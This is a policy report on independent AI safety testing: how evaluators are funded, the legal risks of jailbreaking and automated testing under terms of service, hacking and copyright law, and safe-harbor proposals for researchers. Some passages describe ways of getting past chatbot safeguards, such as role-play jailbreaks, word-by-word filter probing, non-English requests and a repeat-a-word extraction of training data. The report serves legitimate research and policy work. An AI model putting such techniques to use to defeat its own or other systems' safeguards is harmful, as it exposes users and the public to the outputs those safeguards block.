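Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. They estimate that this would raise roughly $10 million to $50 million from each top company. Even the lower figure is more than METR spent in 2024. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and the Frontier Model Forum could provide the initial money. Evaluators would also have to rotate after a set period. Gujarat had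 a rotation rule for environmental auditors, but false reports were still common.

Contributions to that fund would be voluntary at first, which is a serious weakness. Meta set up a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on its platforms, and initially gave the trust $130 million over six years. Meta can't take the money back, but the board still depends on the company to top up the trust. A developer that disliked a pooled fund's reports could stop contributing and wait for the money to run out.

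Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory, as it is for the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies. One authority would decide which evaluators qualify. A separately governed administrator, which neither developers nor evaluators would help run, would collect the fees, assign the evaluators and pay them. The administrator would also keep a reserve for repeat evaluations, and neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto a repeat. These repeats are the closest equivalent to Gujarat's unannounced re-checks, and Duflo and colleagues' reasoning suggests that they shouldn't be the first thing cut when money is short.

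Assigning evaluators would be difficult with so few of them. A purely random draw might send biologists to examine a company's cybersecurity, so the administrator would have to draw from the groups qualified in each subject and exclude those with conflicts. Suppose only three groups can test for biological risk. Each could count on regular work whatever it concluded, so it wouldn't have to please developers. But the administrator would find it hard to drop a group that did poor work, so evaluators might become careless instead of lenient.

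A pooled fund could buy computing credits, but evaluators would still need developers to give them access to unreleased models and internal records. The fund also wouldn't change what evaluators believe or whom they know. If all three groups in the draw came from the same social circle, the draw would still select a group from that circle. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to measure political or ideological conflicts.

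The Forum's signatories suggest embedding several organisations with different viewpoints and letting them publish their disagreements. This would help only if their viewpoints really did differ. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of their fund for new evaluators, which could bring in people from medicine, accounting or industrial safety who have no history with AI developers. They would need time to learn how frontier models work, and most of the specialists best able to teach them belong to the community the newcomers are meant to balance.

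## Legal risks of testing without an invitation

Researchers who test a model without an invitation from its developer avoid many conflicts of interest, but they have less protection if the developer objects. They usually need an account, which means accepting the same terms as any other customer, and an ordinary safety test can easily break those terms. The most likely penalty is losing the account. A developer could also sue for breach of contract or under American laws on computer crime and copyright, though how those laws apply to AI testing is mostly unsettled.

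### How an ordinary test breaks the rules

Suppose a researcher wants to check a claim that a chatbot won't give anyone instructions for self-harm. She writes 500 requests and sends them with a script. When the chatbot refuses, she tries again with a role-play story meant to get past its safeguards, a method known as jailbreaking. Then she changes one word at a time to find which words trigger the filter.

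Each step could break the rules for individual users of ChatGPT or Claude. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect in January 2026. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) incorporate its *Usage Policy*. The current version of that policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms.

| Step in the test | What OpenAI forbids | What Anthropic forbids |
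| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking for self-harm instructions | "any illegal, harmful, or abusive activity" | Promoting or facilitating self-harm, such as by "soliciting methods" |
| Sending the requests by script | To "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" | Access "through automated or non-human means", unless Anthropic permits it |
| Getting past a refusal | To "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" | "jailbreaking or prompt injection" without Anthropic's prior authorisation |
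| Working out how the filter operates | To "reverse engineer, decompile or discover" underlying components | To "decompile, reverse engineer, disassemble" the service |

The first row is the most open to argument, because someone who asks for dangerous instructions in order to report the answer isn't trying to harm anyone. But these prohibitions have no general exception for safety research. Both companies have, however, separately promised some protection to certain researchers.

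Paying for an API, the connection through which other software uses a model, lets a tester use a script, but it doesn't lift the ban on jailbreaking. In June 2025, OpenAI's agreement for business customers also barred them from bypassing safety mitigations, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* had a similar rule in April 2025.

Some clauses could affect publication as well as testing. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to detriment "of any type, including reputational harms". Read literally, that could cover an accurate test with embarrassing results. Anthropic is unlikely to use the clause that way, but a cautious university lawyer would notice it. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* bar customers from disclosing a preview product's output to a third party without Google's permission, although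 a list of models is exempt.

Researchers can ask developers for permission. Anthropic runs verification programmes through which people working on cybersecurity or the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) gives "manipulating the model to contravene our policies" as an example of forbidden conduct, but lets the company make exceptions for scientific or educational reasons. In each case the developer decides, so researchers need approval from the company whose claims they want to test.

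### Warnings and lost accounts

A developer can close an account without first proving anything in court. OpenAI can suspend a user if it determines that the user broke its rules. Anthropic needs only to suspect a violation, and may respond with a warning, slower service, suspension or a permanent ban. Google's help page on its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a milder process: the company notifies users of a confirmed violation and may impose restrictions if they repeat it. But those restrictions can extend to the user's whole Google account, so a researcher could lose access to more than Gemini.

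*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the best available account of what happens in practice. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often, but omits most of the details to protect the researchers' identities. It also reports that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, so suspension is the most likely formal penalty but far from certain. Nobody has published the share of researchers who lose their accounts.

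A laboratory may use the same account for several projects, so a suspension over one aggressive test could interrupt all of them. Opening a new account may be a further violation, since Anthropic forbids people from getting around a ban that way.

In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they examined (OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney). Anthropic and Google now mention one too. An appeal still goes to the company that imposed the penalty, and no company promises in the rules above to restore an account because its owner was doing useful research.

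#### Midjourney and Reid Southen

The clearest public case involves Reid Southen, a film concept artist who tested Midjourney's image generator in late 2023 and found that it would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. In a January 2024 *IEEE Spectrum* article, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that Midjourney banned him after he reported his first results, and again after he reported more from a new account.

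According to Longpre and colleagues, Midjourney suspended Southen without warning or justification. They add that suspensions without refunds can quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and that Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses. Southen is one of the paper's 23 authors, so this isn't an independent account of his case.

Midjourney also changed its terms around that time. The new terms included a warning that if users knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". That clause doesn't mention research, but it could plausibly cover someone who asks for near-copies to document them.

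Midjourney's reason for the well-documented bans is unclear. The bans came soon after public criticism, so it is reasonable to suspect retaliation, but Midjourney might have banned anyone it caught repeatedly generating copyrighted images. To distinguish between these explanations, an outsider would need Midjourney's internal messages or evidence of how it treated users who did the same thing without publicizing it.

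### Contract claims

A developer could sue a researcher for breaking its terms. Under California law, which governs OpenAI's terms, the developer would have to show that the two had a valid contract, that it had met its own obligations, that the researcher broke the contract and that the breach caused a loss.

A developer could often prove the breach easily, but proving a loss would be much harder. Answering 500 requests costs a developer very little, and the researcher may have paid for them. Bad publicity from a critical report is more expensive, but courts are wary of letting a company use contract law to recover losses caused by true statements. In 2023 the social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had collected posts from X for reports on hate speech. X blamed the reports for millions of dollars in lost advertising. A federal judge in California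 dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that it was about punishing the group for its speech. The ruling is encouraging for researchers, but X appealed, and a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

A company can win a contract claim even if its other claims fail. LinkedIn spent years in court with hiQ, a company that copied LinkedIn users' public profiles. In 2022 an appeals court thought the copying probably didn't violate federal computer-crime law. Later that year a trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. But hiQ ran a business on the copied data, so the case is a weak comparison for a university researcher.

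Under OpenAI's terms, most disputes go to a private arbitrator unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account. Either side can still ask a court for an order to stop "unauthorized use or abuse" of the service. A researcher could therefore face a public court case over whether the testing must stop, as well as private arbitration over money. The arbitrator's decision wouldn't set a precedent for later cases.

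Anthropic's consumer terms also make users responsible for the company's losses and legal fees arising from a breach or an "alleged breach". Courts often read such clauses as covering only claims by third parties, so the risk may be smaller than it appears, but the uncertainty might still deter a graduate student.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main American law against hacking. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and companies can sue. In a typical civil case, the company must show that someone accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded their authorised access, and that this caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year.

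For decades it was unclear whether people "exceeded" their access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by breaking a website's terms. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a Georgia police sergeant who had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court ruled that he hadn't violated the Act, which covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, but not people who use areas open to them with a bad motive. It warned that the government's broader reading would make criminals of millions of people who break everyday computer rules.

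This helps AI testers considerably. A researcher with a valid account who asks a chatbot a forbidden question is using a service she is allowed to use, even if its owner dislikes her purpose. A year before *Van Buren*, a federal judge in Washington reached a similar result in *Sandvig v. Barr*. Academics wanted to create fake profiles to test job websites for discrimination, and the judge held that breaking the sites' terms wouldn't in itself be a crime under the Act.

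But the Court in *Van Buren* didn't decide whether only a technical barrier can put part of a computer off limits, or whether a contract can too. It's also unclear what counts as a barrier inside an AI model. A jailbreak that produces a rude poem doesn't seem to give access to any restricted file, but one that extracts another customer's data looks much more like ordinary hacking, even if the attacker only typed a sentence. Many tests fall between these two cases, such as attempts to reveal the hidden instructions a developer gives its model.

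The risk also rises once a company has told a particular person to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held that breaking a website's terms wasn't enough on its own for liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But it found that Power had violated the Act by continuing to access Facebook after the company sent it a letter withdrawing permission and blocked its IP address. A banned researcher who returns under a colleague's name is therefore in a worse legal position than one who has only broken the terms.

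The Justice Department reduced the risk of federal criminal charges in May 2022, when it told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. It defined this as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. The department can reverse the policy without Congress. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing or bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own states' computer-crime laws.

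It is unclear how much AI testing the policy covers. A test of whether an AI agent can be tricked into leaking passwords is plainly security research. A test of whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women is valuable, but the problem it finds would be hard to call a security flaw. Longpre and colleagues propose extending the Department's definition to any unwanted behaviour that a company's rules prohibit. They also point out that generating some kinds of content, particularly images, can be a crime whatever the tester's purpose.

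OpenAI has accused one outside tester of hacking, but in a lawsuit that the tester had started. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, citing ChatGPT answers that reproduced the newspaper's articles. Two months later, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and alleged that the newspaper had paid someone to hack OpenAI's products with deceptive prompts. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Longpre and several co-authors cite this as evidence that the legal risks "are not theoretical". The case shows how readily a company may describe unwelcome prompting as hacking, but OpenAI didn't accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law.

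### Copyright law and the 2024 rulemaking

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act was designed to protect works such as films and software from people who break digital locks. A company suing under it has to show that a technical measure effectively controlled access to a copyrighted work and that someone circumvented it without permission, but not that anyone copied the work. Some deliberate violations for profit are crimes.

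Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. One exemption already protected good-faith security research. In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another that would let researchers study bias in generative AI models. Academics, the Hacking Policy Council (an industry group) and other supporters broadened the request to cover "trustworthiness" research on almost any harmful or unwanted output. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Copyright Office must consult, supported the idea.

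Organisations that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs opposed the exemption because they feared it could help people copy films. A lawyer for another group of copyright owners complained that it could cover "any computer under the sun". The Copyright Office narrowed the request to AI services that people use over the internet, because its supporters had given no example of section 1201 obstructing research on models that researchers run themselves.

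On 25 October 2024 the Librarian refused even this narrower exemption, on the advice of Shira Perlmutter, the head of the U.S. Copyright Office. The office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) gives two main reasons for her advice. The first is that an exemption wouldn't solve the researchers' problem. Because developers run the services, they could close accounts, limit queries and change models even if section 1201 didn't exist.

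Her second reason was that the testing methods researchers had described probably didn't violate section 1201 in the first place. She considered three kinds of barrier:

- **Accounts.** A password system is a classic example of a digital lock, and breaking into one could violate the law. But most district courts have held that using a valid password isn't circumvention, even when the user lacks permission. The same reasoning covers a researcher who opens a new account and then breaks the terms.
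- **Rate limits.** These cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. They don't require a password or anything similar to gain access; they only require users to slow down. A script that waits before trying again is obeying the limit, and OpenAI's own instructions explain how to write one.
- **Safeguards on content.** Filters and safety training don't control access to a work, because an almost unlimited variety of prompts will get through them. A jailbreak is also just another prompt, and nothing in the evidence suggested that the system processes it differently.

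The researchers' petition failed, but the decision's legal reasoning was fairly good news for them. If the Office is right, most jailbreaking doesn't need an exemption from section 1201. The Office added that if section 1201 did apply, the research would probably count as fair use of any copyrighted material. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Copyright Office official Suzy Wilson told reporters that the decision wasn't a judgement on the policy, because the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201". Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Perlmutter suggested Congress or another agency might be better placed to deal with the problem.

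Researchers can't rely on this completely. The Office repeatedly described the evidence before it as thin and stressed that it did not condone breaking a platform's terms. A court could disagree with its reading of the law. The Office also considered only the methods that supporters described, so its conclusions don't cover a researcher who obtains a model's weights by defeating encryption.

Companies still try to use section 1201 against automated access. Google used it to sue SerpApi, which collects Google's search results and sells access to them. A judge dismissed the case in July 2026 but allowed Google to refile it, Masnick and Dark Helmet report in *dmca 1201*, a series of posts on Techdirt. A ruling that Google's defences against scraping count as digital locks would worry anyone who sends a model thousands of automated queries, even though the case isn't about AI testing.

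The next round of exemptions is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sorts the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, though this overview doesn't say whether AI research is among them. Supporters must submit evidence by 7 December 2026, opponents by 22 February 2027, and replies are due by 22 March. The Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will reconsider. The security research exemption should therefore continue until October 2030. It could help with AI tests that look for security flaws, but tests for bias and most other harmful outputs would still fall outside it.

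### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI's subpoenas to several non-profit groups in 2025 are the best-known use of legal process against a developer's critics, though they had nothing to do with testing a model. OpenAI sent them as part of its litigation with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional company. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and it can go to people who are not being sued.

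In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a small AI policy group, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to his home during dinner. He said it demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode had campaigned for SB 53, a California AI safety bill, and had criticised OpenAI's restructuring. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a watchdog that had published a critical dossier on OpenAI's governance, described a similarly broad demand. NBC News reported that at least seven non-profits critical of the company had received subpoenas.

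OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief in support of Musk's case. He said the company wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were working with Musk. He added that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Calvin denied that Musk was behind Encode and called the lawsuit a pretext for intimidating critics. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, said publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

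Kwon's explanation reasonably accounts for the questions about Encode's funding and contacts with Musk. It is much less convincing for the demand for messages with legislators about a state safety bill, which had little to do with Musk's case. The demands give grounds to suspect intimidation but don't prove that OpenAI meant to punish anyone. Whatever the sender's motive, a small organisation has to pay a lawyer to answer a subpoena, and even a demand it successfully resists can take up weeks of its time.

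Because of this, an evaluator might expect demands for its correspondence if it gets into a dispute with a developer, which could discourage whistleblowers from talking to it. The case is not evidence that OpenAI subpoenas people for jailbreaking ChatGPT.

### How well anyone has measured the chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid useful and possibly lawful work because they fear the consequences. It can occur without any retaliation, since a researcher may drop a project because she wrongly believes that a company will sue her.

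Most of the evidence for a chilling effect in AI research comes from Longpre and colleagues, who drew on informal discussions among themselves and with others doing this work. They found that many researchers wait for somebody else to try a kind of test, then copy whatever didn't get that person into trouble. Some share sensitive findings only with close contacts, and others choose milder attacks or test text instead of more disturbing images. These are plausible reactions to unclear rules, but the paper gives no figures for how many researchers behave this way or how many projects they abandoned.

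The paper acknowledges that its sample is skewed because it includes only people who chose to do safety research. The sample excludes anyone the legal risk had deterred completely, so the discussions could understate the problem. They could also overstate it, because the participants were campaigning for protection and had published an open letter asking companies to provide it.

Researchers' choice of models is also ambiguous evidence that they fear suspension. Longpre and colleagues noticed that researchers concentrated on Meta's downloadable models and on OpenAI's models. Nobody can lose an account for breaking the rules with a downloaded model. But such models are also free to run and let researchers study their internals, which would make them popular even if no company had ever suspended anyone. Fear of suspension doesn't easily explain OpenAI's popularity either, since its terms forbid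 much of this testing.

Researchers also publish a great deal of work that seems to break the terms. One jailbreaking study that the Copyright Office considered took its list of 13 forbidden scenarios from OpenAI's usage policy and tested whether models would comply with requests in those scenarios. Such papers show that the rules don't stop everyone, but they don't show how many more there would have been without the rules, or whether the missing ones would have dealt with more dangerous subjects.

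A better study would survey a broad group of researchers, including people who have never tested a closed model, and ask which projects they had changed or dropped and why. If 60 of 200 had dropped a project, with 45 citing lack of money and 15 citing the terms of service, computing credits would probably help more people than legal protection. Researchers could also compare the number and type of tests on a company's models before and after it relaxed its rules, using similar companies that didn't change theirs as a control.

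## Proposals for a safe harbor

Researchers would have less to fear if developers said in advance which tests they wouldn't punish. Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at MIT, and 22 co-authors proposed this in March 2024, in the same paper that reported suspensions of researchers' accounts. The co-authors' expertise ranged from security testing to law. The group also released an open letter asking companies to adopt the idea, and over 350 researchers and advocates signed it, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

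The letter requests a legal safe harbor for "good faith independent AI safety, security, and trustworthiness research". It also asks for independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications for access, so that companies don't choose their own evaluators or suspend people who follow the rules. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes both requests in full.

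A developer that adopted the legal safe harbor would give up its own claims against a researcher, but wouldn't have to pay her legal bills if somebody else sued. According to the letter, the safe harbor would "indemnify" research, but that word normally means covering somebody's losses, which the proposal doesn't require. Longpre and colleagues used "protecting" instead in the version they published at a conference later that year.

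The idea had precedents. Many software companies already promised not to sue people who reported security flaws. In 2022 the Knight First Amendment Institute published a similar proposal for research on social media. The year before, Facebook had disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political ads on its platform.

### What each side would promise

The legal half consists of four commitments by the developer:

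- It won't sue under section 1201, the copyright rule on digital locks.
- It will treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws.
- It will waive the parts of its terms that forbid the research, for that research only.
- It will make known that the researcher acted in good faith if somebody else takes legal action.

The second commitment could also help protect researchers from prosecution, because a prosecutor would struggle to argue that a researcher broke into a system whose owner had given permission in advance.

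Under the technical half of the proposal, the developer would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. It wouldn't restrict a project for being against the company's interests. It would also offer an appeal and reinstate any researcher it had wrongly penalised. "All reasonable efforts" is softer than the flat promise not to sue, probably because automated filters will sometimes suspend researchers by mistake.

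In return, researchers would have to:

- test only the systems that the developer's policy covers
- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days
- avoid harming users, disrupting the service or destroying data
- leave other people's data alone, and if a flaw exposes some, stop testing, report it and delete every copy.

Most of these duties come from software security, but the protection would also cover tests for other prohibited outputs, such as hate speech or instructions for self-harm.

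Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of the proposal's legal protections is that the developer must not be the only judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved that judgement for themselves in 2024. Under the proposal, a court could examine what the researcher did. She therefore can't be certain of protection when she starts, but a promise that the company could cancel by doubting her good faith would protect her much less.

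### Who would approve the research

Some developers have programmes that give selected researchers access. Longpre and colleagues argue that these are no substitute for a safe harbor because they are underfunded, admit too narrow a range of people and leave the company in charge. Applicants without connections may never get a reply, and researchers had a "strong impression" that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped. That evidence is anecdotal, but any company that picks its own testers can leave out those it expects to be harshest, and the public won't see the rejected applications.

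Developers could instead let universities, government bodies or non-profits approve researchers. Each institution would have its own keys to the developer's models and would be responsible for any misuse that the developer traced to those keys. Longpre and colleagues suggest recruiting these institutions through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American programme that shares computing and data with researchers.

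Longpre and colleagues cite a precedent in which the University of Michigan acted as the intermediary for independent access to Meta's user data. But Michael Wagner, the independent observer of Meta's research project with academics on the 2020 US election, described the arrangement in *Science* in 2023 as "independence by permission". Longpre and colleagues recognise a similar danger, that AI companies might accept only a few partners or exclude critical ones.

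The other alternative is to review suspensions afterwards. An appendix to the paper combines the two approaches:

1. The researcher registers her plan in advance, including her institution, her account key, her timetable and the forbidden topics she will test.
2. If the company's filters flag an account, the company looks for a matching registration. If there isn't one, it can suspend the account.
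3. If there is one, the company checks whether the institution is a recognised one, whether the violations fit the plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules.
4. If it still has concerns, it can suspend the account and explain why to the institution.
5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who would apply published criteria within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

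### How it would work for one researcher

Suppose a university researcher registers a plan to test whether a chatbot will explain how to make poisonous gas from household products. She sends 200 requests in English and 200 in Hindi. The chatbot refuses all the English requests but answers 23 of the Hindi ones. She reports this to the developer on 1 March. On 4 March an automated system suspends her account, which her laboratory also uses for two other projects.

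If the developer has made both promises, its staff should find her registration and restore the account. Suppose they refuse and she appeals. She wins by 3 April, when the 30 days run out. The developer announces that it has fixed the flaw, so she repeats the Hindi requests in May and finds that four still work. On 30 May, 90 days after her report, she publishes both failure rates but leaves out the recipes.

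| What the developer has promised | Her account | Her legal position | What she can publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Closed, unless the developer chooses to reopen it | The developer could sue her for breaking its terms | The March result, at her own risk |
| Not to sue | Closed, unless the developer chooses to reopen it | The developer has given up its claims | The March result |
| Not to suspend | Open again after the appeal | The developer could still sue | Both results, at her own risk |
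| Both | Open again after the appeal | The developer has given up its claims | Both results |

The technical promise matters more once a researcher has started work, because a developer is much more likely to close her account than to sue her. Without that promise, the developer can close her account and then say it has fixed the flaw, and she can't check. The legal promise probably matters more before she starts. A university lawyer who reads the chatbot's terms might refuse to approve the project, and a guaranteed appeal against suspension wouldn't remove the worry about a lawsuit.

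One disclosure in 2023 went fairly smoothly without a formal safe harbor. A team made up largely of Google DeepMind researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, and it eventually produced pieces of its training data, including a real person's contact details. The team told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later, on 28 November. The news site 404 Media then reported that the same request now produced a warning about a possible violation of OpenAI's terms. Google's researchers could presumably rely on the company's lawyers, but a graduate student who wanted to repeat the experiment would have had more reason to worry.

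### Objections and replies

Longpre and colleagues address the concern that bad actors could pose as researchers by making protection depend on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who extracts instructions for a weapon and never reports the flaw would get no protection. They add that the current rules discourage honest researchers from studying weaknesses that attackers exploit anyway.

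This is a good answer for the legal safe harbor, since companies don't depend much on lawsuits to stop criminals. It is weaker for the technical safe harbor, because an impostor who has already received a dangerous answer still has it after the company closes the account.

Registration would make it much easier for companies to tell researchers from attackers. If a developer's filters flagged 10,000 accounts in a week and 20 belonged to researchers, staff might have to read thousands of conversations to find them without registration. With it, a computer could match the keys, and staff could concentrate on the few accounts whose users claim protection. An impostor would also have to deceive a university that has its own reasons to check, though a stolen key could still work for a while.

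The drawback is that people without an institution might get no protection. The paper's main example is Midjourney's ban on Reid Southen, but as an individual artist he would probably have failed the test of belonging to a recognised research institution. Many journalists might fail it too. A university or non-profit could sponsor them, but they would then need a gatekeeper's approval again.

**Dangerous outputs could spread.** The 90-day convention assumes that the company can fix the flaw in that time. But jailbreaks often work on several developers' models, so one company's fix can leave the others exposed, and nobody can repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A working recipe for a nerve agent would also be just as dangerous after 90 days.

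The proposed rules require researchers to keep details confidential for longer if publishing them would be illegal, but plenty of dangerous information is legal to publish. Longpre and colleagues note that disclosure policies typically have stricter criteria for the most dangerous exploits, but don't draft any for AI. A good rule might let researchers publish how often a model failed and on what kind of request, while withholding the prompts and answers. This would make results harder for other researchers to check, so the restriction should probably apply only to the most dangerous subjects.

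One company's promise doesn't bind anyone else, as Longpre and colleagues accept. A developer can't authorise a crime, so they recommend that governments issue clear guidance and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbors. A developer also can't waive the claims of a film studio whose work its model has copied, or of a bank that has built the model into its app.

A company can still reduce these risks. GitHub, which hosts software projects, promises not to notify law enforcement about good-faith violations of its bug bounty policy. It won't give a researcher's name to a third party without her written permission. It may pass on other details of her report, but only after the third party commits not to take legal action against her. A court could presumably still order GitHub to reveal the name.

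Longpre and colleagues wrote their proposal for American law and warn that other countries' rules may differ substantially. They also concede that the counterarguments deserve fuller treatment and that the trade-offs need more empirical study. One useful study would compare misuse at a company before and after it adopted a safe harbor.

### What companies have adopted

Software security has the most experience with these promises. In 2022 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting flaws, introduced standard wording called the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which saves researchers from interpreting a different legal text for every company. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found it in only 171 of 590 programmes, or 29%, although HackerOne describes it as widely adopted. The figure is rough because pwnkit, which makes an automated hacking tool, counted only the programmes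 visible to its own account.

The same audit found that 131 programmes banned automated testing and only two explicitly allowed it. A similar ban would badly weaken a safe harbor for AI, because researchers usually send their test questions with a script.

#### The developers' own policies

Longpre and colleagues compared seven AI companies in early 2024 and found that none had a full safe harbor. They gave partial credit to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere, and gave none to Google, Inflection and Midjourney. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks if testers reported the harmful outputs, but it made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI came closest to a full safe harbor. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, it extended its protections to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The researchers weren't sure what these phrases covered, but the extension is the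 clearest sign that the campaign changed a company's policy.

A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Developers continued to choose many of their own testers. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026) describes OpenAI's network of outside testers. The company vets them and assigns them to projects, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year.

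Anthropic offers outsiders several ways to report flaws, on very different terms. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) promises not to sue people who report ordinary security flaws in good faith, but it excludes "red-teaming" and "adversarial testing of our models". The May 2026 rules for its public bug bounty, which pays for reports of security flaws, similarly put jailbreaks and harmful content out of scope and gave an email address for reporting them. Anthropic remained the sole judge of a researcher's good faith, but it promised that flaws reported before any change to the policy would stay under the old rules.

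Anthropic invites some people to jailbreak its models through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers to a set of questions about biological threats. Accepted applicants get free access to a model, but they must sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't publish any jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it. These restrictions may be reasonable for recipes and attack methods, but they also mean that participants can't freely tell the public how well the safeguards worked, which is the purpose of an outside check on a safety claim.

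#### Flaw-disclosure programmes

A promise not to punish researchers doesn't oblige a company to read their reports. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and 33 co-authors therefore proposed a wider system. Researchers would use a standard form and follow common rules of engagement. Each developer would run a disclosure programme that accepted reports of many kinds of flaw and included a legal safe harbor. Shared infrastructure would send each report to everyone it affected. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), Longpre and Appel called on developers to invest in this.

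In the poison-gas example, the form would record the model's version and the Hindi requests that worked. The developer would have a team whose job was to reproduce the failure, and other companies could test their own chatbots for the same weakness before the researcher published.

#### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne introduced its second standard text, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. It covers tests for unintended outputs and attempts to get past a model's safeguards, so it addresses the biggest gap in most earlier policies. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, give it a limited exemption from conflicting terms, and not sue or report the researcher. The company also agrees to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work (HackerOne, 2026).

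HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* also meets the condition that Longpre and colleagues thought most important. Under its guidance, a company shouldn't decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and it can't withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to established best practice.

But the text protects researchers only at companies that adopt it, and only for AI systems those companies own or control. New HackerOne programmes get the software safe harbor by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Adopting it doesn't change which products or flaws a programme accepts, so a company could display the badge while keeping its main chatbot out of scope. The AI safe harbor is also mostly a legal promise. Its exemption from a company's terms should remove the usual reason for a ban, but HackerOne's announcement doesn't mention suspensions or appeals.

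The announcement didn't name any adopters either. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but in the public record of Anthropic's bug bounty from May 2026, the entry for the AI safe harbor is blank. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic hadn't adopted it. The record of an older reporting scheme, which Anthropic (2026) has closed, shows that it did have the software version.

### The EU Code and American policy

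The EU's Code of Practice contains the broadest written protection that several frontier developers have accepted. After releasing one of the riskiest models, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory must not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for their tests or for publishing the results, so the Code covers both parts of the 2024 proposal.

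In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, create a significant risk to public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company can't use that procedure to delay publication by more than 30 business days, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. That limit is about six weeks, less than half the 90 days usually allowed before disclosure in software.

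The Code protects evaluators who get access through this process. The developer publishes the selection criteria and assesses the applications, so a researcher it turns down can't rely on this protection if she tests the model anyway. The Code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains this protection.

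American support has mostly consisted of recommendations. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) pointed out that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but not AI safety research. California's 2025 expert report described a safe harbor as a way to encourage more evidence about AI risks. Rishi Bommasani helped write both that report and the 2024 proposal, so the report isn't a fully independent endorsement.

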